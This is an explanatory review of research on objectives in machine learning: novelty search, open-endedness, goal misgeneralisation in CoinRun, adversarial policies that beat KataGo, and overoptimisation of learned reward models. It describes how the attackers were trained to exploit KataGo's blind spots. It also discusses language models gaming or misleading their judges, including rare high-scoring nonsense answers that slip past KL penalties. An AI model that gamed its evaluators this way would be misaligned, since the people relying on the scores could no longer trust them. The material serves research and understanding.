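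Lehman and Stanley drew a wider conclusion from results like these in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011). They argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful a small improvement in the score is as a guide to reaching it. The intermediate discoveries that lead to the goal, which they call stepping stones, often don't resemble it. They suggest that searching for a fixed objective may limit what evolutionary computing, and even machine learning as a whole, can achieve. Their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) extends the argument to science, invention and careers. For example, the first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for other purposes.

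The historical examples are weaker evidence than the experiments. People remember the undirected tinkering that led to computers and forget the tinkering that produced nothing useful, so the examples don't show how often it succeeds. Direct pursuit has also achieved some very ambitious goals, notably with programs that search for proofs a computer can check. The thesis is most convincing for goals whose stepping stones nobody can recognise in advance. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective.

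### Choosing what counts as new

Novelty search also depends on a person deciding which differences in behaviour count. Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final position. In *Quality Diversity* (2016), Stanley and two colleagues describe this measure as highly aligned with the goal, since a robot that keeps finding new final positions in a maze will eventually reach the exit. A search for new patterns of wheel speed might never reach it. The choice of measure therefore gave the search some information about the task, without specifying where the robot should go.

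The search still solved the hard maze reliably when this measure was changed to record 200 positions along the robot's path, and even when it recorded only which quarter of the maze the robot finished in. But when the measure was the distance to the exit, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded, because a robot in a dead end and one on the correct route can be equally far from the exit, and this measure doesn't distinguish them.

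Critics add that novelty is itself an objective, and mathematically they are right. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, write it as a quantity to maximise, but point out that it changes as the archive grows. A place that earns a high score at first earns a low one after many robots have visited it, so the same rule for calculating novelty rewards different behaviour over time.

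Novelty search also loses its advantage when new behaviour is too easy to produce. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could wander into the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and selection for closeness in 2, which is not a significant difference. A robot could finish somewhere new by leaving in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, likewise found no advantage for novelty alone on a task with a much larger space of solutions. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, note that an agent searching for novelty can also mistake random noise for discovery, as when it keeps watching a television that shows only static.

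### Combining quality and diversity

Novelty search doesn't reward improving a solution once it has found one. Quality-diversity methods are designed to correct this by searching for the best example of each kind of behaviour. MAP-Elites, one of the best known, divides the possible behaviours into cells, such as squares on a map of the maze. It keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each cell, so a robot on the correct route doesn't compete with one in a dead end closer to the exit.

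Such methods can succeed where a search for the objective fails. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) describes 60 generated mazes that selection for closeness to the goal never solved in 50 runs, but that a quality-diversity method could solve. However, the researchers kept only mazes with this property, so the result shows that such mazes exist but not how common they are.

Combining the two aims doesn't always beat novelty alone. Liu and colleagues tested plain novelty search on six deceptive maze tasks, and it did better than two combined methods on every one. It succeeded in 10% to 80% of runs, compared with 0% to 30% for MAP-Elites and 0% to 40% for a more advanced quality-diversity method. Lehman and Stanley report an earlier experiment by Jean-Baptiste Mouret in which novelty alone solved the maze fastest, but novelty combined with closeness to the goal found more exact solutions.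 This may explain part of the disagreement, since the better method may depend on whether someone needs any solution or a very good one.

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, solved a deceptive maze without rewarding novelty. They gave a robot points for each step that brought it closer to the exit, but added up the points separately for different regions of the maze. To choose a parent for the next generation, their method puts the regions in random order, keeps the robots with the best score in the first region, and uses the following regions to break ties. A robot that does unusually well in one region can therefore have descendants even if its total score is poor.

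When the search used a single total score, it never reached the exit. When the score was split into 4, 16 or 64 regions, it did, and it found the best solution faster than MAP-Elites. Lehman and Stanley had closed by advising readers to be ready to give up their highest goals if they want to reach them. Boldi and colleagues reply that "you must be willing to decompose them". The maze result is good evidence that the problem was how the search used the objective, since the regional scores add up to the same total that had failed.

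### What makes learning open-ended

Lehman and Stanley hoped that novelty search would also help with open-endedness, the ability of a process such as natural evolution to keep producing new things. They defined it simply as the continual production of novelty. By that standard, a robot that keeps finishing at slightly different points in a solved maze is part of an open-ended process, though they admit people would find this underwhelming. Researchers still disagree about the definition, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes.

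Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, propose that a problem is open-ended if an agent can keep improving only by continually learning more about it. They study bandits, which are games where an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward, and the game itself never changes. For each level of reward ρ, they define a quantity they call the bit-equivalent:

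B(ρ) = the smallest value of I(θ; A) that allows an expected reward of at least ρ

Here θ is the unknown facts about the game and A is the agent's action. I(θ; A) is the mutual information between them, which measures how much information about those facts the action must reflect. In a game with eight levers, three bits are enough to identify any lever, so no level of reward can require more than three bits. Zhu and Van Roy call a game open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over time, grows at least in proportion to playing time.

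Unbounded reward therefore does not make a problem open-ended. Suppose a player types a number and receives that many points. The reward has no limit, but once the player knows the rule, they have nothing left to learn. A less obvious case is an endless row of slot machines whose average payouts are independent and have no upper limit. The player can always hope to find a better machine by trying more of them. But identifying the best machine tried so far takes at most about 10 bits after 1,000 plays, and about 20 after a million. The information needed grows ever more slowly, so this game isn't open-ended either.

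Zhu and Van Roy construct a game called the insatiable linear bandit. It has infinitely many switches, and the reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus some noise. The values are unknown and average −1, so turning on an untested switch usually loses points. About 16% of the switches have positive values, and the agent has to find them. Any agent needs at least 2.9 bits of information for each extra point of expected reward.

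An agent that only ever considers the first 100 switches stops improving, and one that considers all of them at once turns on far too many bad ones. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent can succeed by starting with a few switches and gradually considering more. The agent changes what it is trying to learn, but its objective, the total reward, stays the same.

### Whether a fixed goal rules out open-ended intelligence

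In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) argue that a system with a fixed purpose must eventually stop developing. They say a purpose determines which signals are relevant to the system. They assume that more relevant experience never makes an ideal learner worse, and that its performance has an upper limit. Under these assumptions, performance must level off, and they conclude that only a change of purpose can restart progress.

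The insatiable bandit is a counterexample to the general claim, because its reward has no upper limit and the agent never runs out of useful things to learn. Learning may never end even when the reward has an upper limit. In a second version of the game, the agent's expected reward always stays below 1. The agent needs at least 11 bits of information to reach 0.99 and at least 24 to reach 0.9999, and the number of bits required grows without limit as the reward approaches 1. Hegelich and colleagues could fairly answer that such tiny gains hardly count as progress, but this doesn't apply to the first version.

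Their better reply is that the agent only learns more facts of the same kind, the values of more switches, and never needs a new concept. This is true of the bandit, so the example doesn't show that a fixed goal can lead to new kinds of ideas. But a fixed goal doesn't prevent them either. A researcher whose only aim was to cure a disease might have to invent new instruments and theories.

In other accounts of open-endedness, the system changes how it thinks. *A Matter of Time* (2026) requires an agent that can revise the rules and distinctions it uses to decide what is relevant. Momennejad and Raileanu require a small set of basic operations, such as comparing or retrieving, and rules for combining them into an unlimited range of solutions. An agent could seemingly do either without changing its final goal. Momennejad and Raileanu even propose predicting the next basic operation as a training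 objective for such a system.

Hegelich and colleagues include a change of purpose in their definition, so a fixed-goal system cannot meet it, however much it learns. Yet they also want to give their system a built-in directive to construct new purposes whenever the old ones stop producing progress. That directive works much like novelty search, in which the rule stays the same while its target changes. They add that the system must be able to revise its own goals, presumably including this directive. It would then need some standard for deciding whether a revision was an improvement, which is the difficulty Häggström raised about the paperclip maximiser.

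## Game-playing programs that win in training and fail outside it

Lehman and Stanley's robots failed in the maze where they had evolved. Other programs do very well in training but fail when the situation changes. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, still played to win but misjudged a kind of position it had rarely met. An agent trained on the video game CoinRun still played skilfully but went to the wrong place. Neither failure came from a flawed reward, whereas a flawed reward did cause failures in some language models that were trained on scores from another trained model.

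### How a weak program beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest Go program with public code. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program searches possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. KataGo learned by playing huge numbers of games against itself (self-play), and training adjusted the network to copy the moves the search ranked highest and to predict the winner.

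Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program whose only aim was to beat KataGo:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo so that it could not learn, and gave the attacker a random network.
2. The attacker played the frozen copy and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies.
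4. Once the attacker was winning often enough, they switched to a later version of KataGo or allowed it more search.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules favoured the attacker. The researchers then banned KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

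They repeated the training against the patched version, and the new attacker exploited a more serious weakness. The attacker builds a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring at many points, but its estimated probability of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

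This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the unpatched version, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker used about 14% of KataGo's computing budget.

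The attacker is a poor player, and amateurs beat it. KataGo beats the amateurs, who beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, as in rock-paper-scissors.

People can also use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice. He studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several more leading Go programs in the same way.

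### Attempts to close the gap

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions with such rings. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original attacker with only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further. It used a slightly different ring and won 47% of 400 games against the same version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

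Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was Wu's, which had by then been trained for more than another year. For the second, they trained the attacker and the defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks might evaluate groups by a local method that fails on large ones. The table shows how often an attacker beat each defender at 65,536 visits per move.

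| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the nine-round defender, beat that defender in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Practice on rings left other weaknesses. One attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits without using a ring, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit.

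KataGo is still extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. The following month Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said on a livestream that people can beat the best programs by "playing dumb" with chaotic moves, even after giving the program nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his remark but no new test games, so it is consistent with Pelrine's results but weaker evidence.

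### Why self-play missed the weakness

Rings like these rarely arise in self-play, because a strong player seldom builds a hopeless group just to encircle the stones around it. If such a ring decided one game in 100,000, losing all of those games would lower a program's win rate by only 0.001 percentage points, so training would do little to correct the mistake. But an attacker that can create a ring in every game can exploit the same mistake to beat the program nearly every time.

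Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause, since the vision transformer had the same weakness. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent that shares its blind spots and so never takes advantage of them. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training evidently doesn't reach it.

The network may also have learned a shortcut. A group's safety depends partly on how many empty points it touches. *natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* describes a simple way to count them by starting at one stone and moving from neighbour to neighbour, adding up the empty points and never stepping straight back. This works on a line of stones, but on a ring the count returns to its starting point and continues, so three empty points could be counted as six or nine. To avoid this, the network would have to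 keep track of every stone already counted, which is harder to learn. The two methods usually give the same count in normal games. The shortcut would explain why KataGo overrates the safety of its rings, but this remains a hypothesis about what happens inside the network.

Blind spots can also have causes other than rare positions. Queen Mary University of London describes a study of Nim, a game in which players take matches from heaps and mathematicians know the best move in every position. Trained agents could do well on small boards, but their predictions became little better than guesses as the boards grew. Removing a single match can change who is winning, so similarity to earlier positions is a poor guide to which player is ahead.

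### Whether KataGo overfitted

KataGo wins new games against professionals, so it did not just memorise its training games. Whether it overfitted depends on what its success in self-play was meant to represent. It became far better at beating ordinary opponents, so it did not overfit if that was the aim. But if the aim was to beat anyone at all, it came close to overfitting, because its score improved for years while an amateur with the right trick could still beat it.

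Distribution shift describes the failure better than overfitting does, though unusually, an opponent chooses the new situations. The usual remedies for overfitting would not have helped, because held-out self-play games would also contain almost no rings. Testing on them would not have revealed the weakness or given a reason to stop training early.

The nine-round defender is a clearer case of overfitting. With enough search, it beat the attackers it had trained against in more than 95% of games, but it lost to new versions of the ring that people find no harder to handle.

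### The CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but it usually ignored the coin.

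In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that chose at random between running right and jumping right did almost as well, getting it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the path of anything moving right. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

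The reward was correct throughout training, but it did not determine which goal the agent would learn. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end both earned 10 points on every training level, so the scores could not show which goal the agent had learned. In such cases, the goal a network learns depends on which is easier for it to learn. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced desires for food and love.

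More varied training helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and placing more coins at random helped further. A rough calculation shows why 2% could be enough. In 100,000 levels, 2,000 would have a moved coin. An agent that only ran right would miss about four in ten of these coins and lose about 0.8% of all available points. This loss is small, but training can reduce it by making the agent go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

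The remedy is sometimes harder to apply. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. As they spread the cheese over a gradually larger area around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large. Developers also have to know what to vary. In these games the misleading clue was obvious because the researchers had put it there, but a real task may contain many that nobody has noticed.

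Sometimes training leaves the correct goal ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, so its rewards didn't show whether colour or shape mattered. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

An agent can also learn to treat a means as an end. In a fourth game, an agent earned points only by opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

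### What the agent had learned to pursue

The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits "go right" better than "go to the wall". When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The agent had an actor that chose moves and a critic that predicted future points. The critic's prediction was highest just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference to it. The actor therefore followed neither the real reward nor the critic's estimate of it.

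Researchers have since tried to correct the goal directly. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 new levels without receiving any points. Their method produced two possible goals, the coin and the end of the level, and a person could pick the right one from a pair of pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. When it pursued both goals equally, without a person's choice, it got the coin in 65.42%. Both results are improvements, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The method belongs to the company Aligned AI, which has not made it public.

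*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to make its largest regret as small as possible, where regret is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. Ordinary training maximises the average score, so an agent can come very close to the maximum while failing on the rare levels where the coin and the end are apart. Under the proposed objective, failing on those levels counts as a large regret however rare they are. In small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more resistant to goal misgeneralisation than standard training, although they did not always find the ideal behaviour. These methods can only help if the training program can generate levels that separate the two goals.

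### Failures of competence and failures of goal

KataGo's failure was one of competence, because it was still playing to win but its estimate of who was winning was badly wrong. The CoinRun agent's failure was goal misgeneralisation, because it dealt with the obstacles well but went to the wrong place. Giving KataGo extra search lowered the attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%, whereas more skill would only get the CoinRun agent to the wrong place sooner.

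Researchers cannot tell from a low score which failure has occurred, so Langosco and colleagues proposed a test. It uses an agent's path to estimate the probability that the agent was pursuing some goal rather than following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it. They tried the test on paths they had constructed in a small grid. The test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and about 7% to one that mostly wandered at random. The test needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

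Langosco and colleagues argue that failures of goal may be more dangerous than failures of competence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. The argument is mostly persuasive, but KataGo's defeats show that an opponent can deliberately trigger a failure of competence, so it need not be an accident. Wang and colleagues warn of similar failures in automated trading and self-driving cars. Still, an agent that fails through incompetence does not usually work towards the harm it causes, whereas a skilled agent with a harmful goal would.

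The CoinRun agent was harmless because it could act only inside a game, but it shows that a correct reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. Developers could therefore end up with an agent that has a harmful goal they never specified, but someone who wanted a paperclip maximiser could not be sure of getting one by rewarding paperclips. The experiment does not show that a trained agent would plan around a single goal or resist correction.

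### Whether superhuman play with such gaps is intelligence

KataGo's weakness is in its play on the board, so it is separate from Müller and Cannon's question about whether a Go program could think beyond the board. In *David beats Go-liath*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats the weakness as a reason to doubt the word "superhuman". He points to a 15-game series in which Pelrine, who was not a professional, beat a top program 14 times. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports a related argument by Julian Togelius and colleagues that a model can be superhuman at one game and still break down after small changes to the game's design.

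By Legg and Hutter's definition and by Chollet's, KataGo showed little intelligence even before anyone found the weakness, because it had mastered only one game, and only after an enormous amount of practice. The failed defences are stronger evidence of inefficient learning than the defeats are. People can easily teach a novice to deal with a ring, but KataGo still had not learned a general answer after a great many training games that began with a ring on the board.

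Defenders of KataGo can reply that people also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Optical illusions and conjuring tricks fool intelligent people, and Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that subtle changes to images affect human as well as machine perception. The comparison is also unfair to KataGo in one respect, because its attacker practised against a frozen copy, which nobody can do with a human champion. An attacker might find equally silly mistakes in a person who played enough trial games without learning from them.

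This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single blind spot rules out intelligence, but people learn from their defeats. As 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, Shin lost the first game of his match badly after an early move by KataGo surprised him, and then won the next two. KataGo's network does not change during a match, so the same trick can beat it repeatedly until someone retrains it. If intelligence includes adapting to new situations, this inability counts against KataGo more than the original mistake does. A program could in principle overcome it, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning how to beat it.

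## Language models trained against a learned judge

KataGo and the CoinRun agent failed even though their rewards were correct. Chatbot developers usually have no correct reward, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. They train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer, and train the chatbot to get high scores from that network. In experiments, the answers improve at first but often get worse if the optimisation continues, even while the scores keep rising. These results are mainly about whether strong optimisation is useful. They are weak evidence about whether it is dangerous, because most of the models only wrote text for other programs to score.

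### How a judge learns from people's choices

Researchers call the standard method reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has three steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. People do this many thousands of times.
2. Developers train the second network, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people picked. It can then act as a judge of new answers.
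3. The language model writes more answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to produce ones that get high scores.

In the second step, developers usually turn the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person will pick A is 73%. Training adjusts the judge until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The score is still a proxy for answer quality, because the judge may mispredict people's choices, and people may choose an answer that only looks good.

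### The 2022 experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of answers changes as optimisation continues. Having people rate so many answers would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the true quality. They had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used its choices to train smaller proxy judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy judge and scored its answers with the gold model. The language models were versions of GPT-3, which is very weak by 2026 standards.

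The experiments used two methods to optimise the proxy score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts those parameters to raise the score.

They measured the amount of optimisation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimised system's answers have moved from the original model's. It is the average, over the optimised system's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If every answer the system gives is ten times as likely as before, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n.

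If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the original model's average answer, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. α and β are fitted to the data. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement.

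For example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n sampling:

| d | Number of answers to choose from | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.0 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer, though the proxy score would rise the whole way. Whatever the values of α and β, the improvement under this formula falls to zero at twice its peak distance. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The reinforcement-learning formula probably doesn't hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

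Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. Because they made the prediction before seeing those results, it is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so the divergence can't be used to compare the two methods. The methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

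Larger judges had a smaller β, so quality rose further before it fell. Training judges on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the results substantially, whereas going through the same ones four times made no difference. A larger language model gained less because it started from better answers, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

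The problem also occurs in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. The paper used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality.

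### Why true quality falls

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimising a measure can separate it from the goal. The length of an answer illustrates the first three:

- **Regressional:** The measure contains some random error, so the highest scorers have partly been lucky. If length is a rough guide to quality, the longest answer is probably good, but not as good as its length suggests.
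- **Extremal:** The measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Longer answers may be better up to a page, while ten pages are mostly padding.
- **Causal:** The measure and the goal go together without the measure causing the goal. Well-informed people may write longer answers, but adding words does not make anyone better informed.
- **Adversarial:** Someone with different goals takes advantage of the measure. A capable language model might work out what the judge checks and write answers to mislead it.

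Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline in quality found in 2022, because with such errors quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the extremal kind, although they did not test the four kinds separately. They thought their models were too weak for the adversarial kind, and warned that their formulas might fail for models capable of it.

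*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to deal with, because anyone who knows the size of the error can lower their expectations to match. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because the measure works well until optimisation goes beyond the range of typical cases.

This decline resembles overfitting, but it also involves a distribution shift. A judge learns from pairs of answers written by the original model, and optimisation then produces answers unlike any in those pairs. Held-out pairs from the original model wouldn't include such answers either, but Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that judges with equal error on held-out pairs withstood optimisation about equally well. Held-out error may therefore be useful for comparing judges, even if it can't show where quality will start to fall.

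### When the judge makes huge errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that strict selection is risky when huge errors are more common than huge merit. Such errors have a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are rare but not extremely rare.

Suppose true quality lies between 0 and 1, and a score is the quality plus an error. To score at least 10, a perfect answer needs an error of at least 9, while a worthless answer needs at least 10. If the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^2.5, which is a heavy tail, the perfect answer is 30% more likely to reach 10. To reach 100, the errors needed are 99 and 100, and the perfect answer is only 2.5% more likely to succeed. An extremely high score is almost entirely the result of a huge error, so the top scorers are barely better than answers picked at random. Moderate selection still helps, so as selection gets stronger, average quality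 first rises and then returns to its starting level.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also prove that quality can fall without limit if the error in the judge's scores depends on quality, even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality. It is enough for the errors on the worst answers to have the heaviest tail, because the highest scores then come mostly from those answers.

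El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the risk with a simulated recommendation program. The measure reflected the user's tastes accurately but underestimated how addictive the recommendations were. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. True satisfaction was 986 for the version that scored highest on the measure, and 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee that the top scorer is safe.

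The goal sometimes falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, as in a case Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse where the error depends on the goal. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing both how large the errors can be and which answers they affect.

### KL penalties

Developers usually limit optimisation by subtracting a penalty from the judge's score:

average score − λ × KL divergence from the original model

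A larger λ keeps the answers closer to the original model's, which the judge scores more reliably. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this may not work if the scores have a heavy tail. A model could then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in usefulness.

For example, suppose one answer in a million is nonsense to which the judge mistakenly gives 10,000 points. A model could learn to give such an answer once in a thousand requests and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 10 points, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. The penalty is small because the divergence is an average, and 99.9% of the answers have barely changed. With a heavy tail, there are always rarer answers with scores high enough to make this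 worthwhile.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two openly available judges. The scores of sampled text mostly appeared light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but the best ones were so improbable that using one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 units of divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. So the loophole was not worth using in that judge, at least with the strings they found.

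In Kwa and colleagues' model, if the judge's errors have light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty improves the answers without limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so if their judges' errors also had light tails, those errors probably weren't independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think independence is unlikely in practice. They conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why training with imperfect judges has worked as well as it has.

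In the 2022 experiment, a KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as early stopping. It ended the improvement sooner but did not produce better answers at any given divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. To choose the penalty's weight, λ, well, developers must already know how far the model can move before the judge becomes unreliable, which is what they were trying to find out.

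### Setting a budget from the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, try to work out the permissible divergence from the number of comparisons used to train the judge. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the average improvement can never exceed:

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

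K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a request. Both limits come from the fact that the best of N random values from a normal distribution is typically no more than about σ√(2 log N) above the average. A divergence of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, but the judge has information about at most 2pM relevant ones. Moving further than the comparisons can justify brings no benefit, so the recommended K is about log(pM).

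More comparisons allow more optimisation, but with sharply diminishing returns. If pM is 10,000, the recommended limit is about 9.2. Having a hundred times as many comparisons raises the limit only to about 13.8 and the greatest possible improvement by just over a fifth.

The experiments used a gold judge of 70 billion parameters, proxy judges of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best quality each judge could produce rose roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest judge, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but log M without the square root explained 99.0%. The difference was small for the larger judges too, though statistically significant. The evidence is therefore much stronger for diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

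Developers can't yet use the recommended limit to find the point at which quality starts to fall. Nobody knows p for a real chatbot, and the theorem limits the improvement but doesn't predict when that point will come. Aouad and colleagues found the peak in the experiments by looking at the gold scores, which a developer working with real human preferences would not have.

### Stopping at a known angle

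*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a stopping rule that guarantees the true reward won't decline, provided developers know how far the proxy can differ from it. The rule comes from a geometric analysis of an agent with a fixed list of situations and actions.

An agent's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. If these frequencies are used as coordinates, each possible behaviour is a point, and together the points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a behaviour earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ.

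Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is below 90°, this also increases the true reward. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow that face. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so it may eventually start to reduce the true reward.

Suppose the angle between the two rewards is at most 30°:

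- The path first slides along a face in a direction 50° away from the proxy's. The true reward's direction is then at most 80° from the path, so the true reward still increases.
- At the next face, the path would turn to 70° from the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction could now be 100° away, in which case the true reward would fall. Training stops here.

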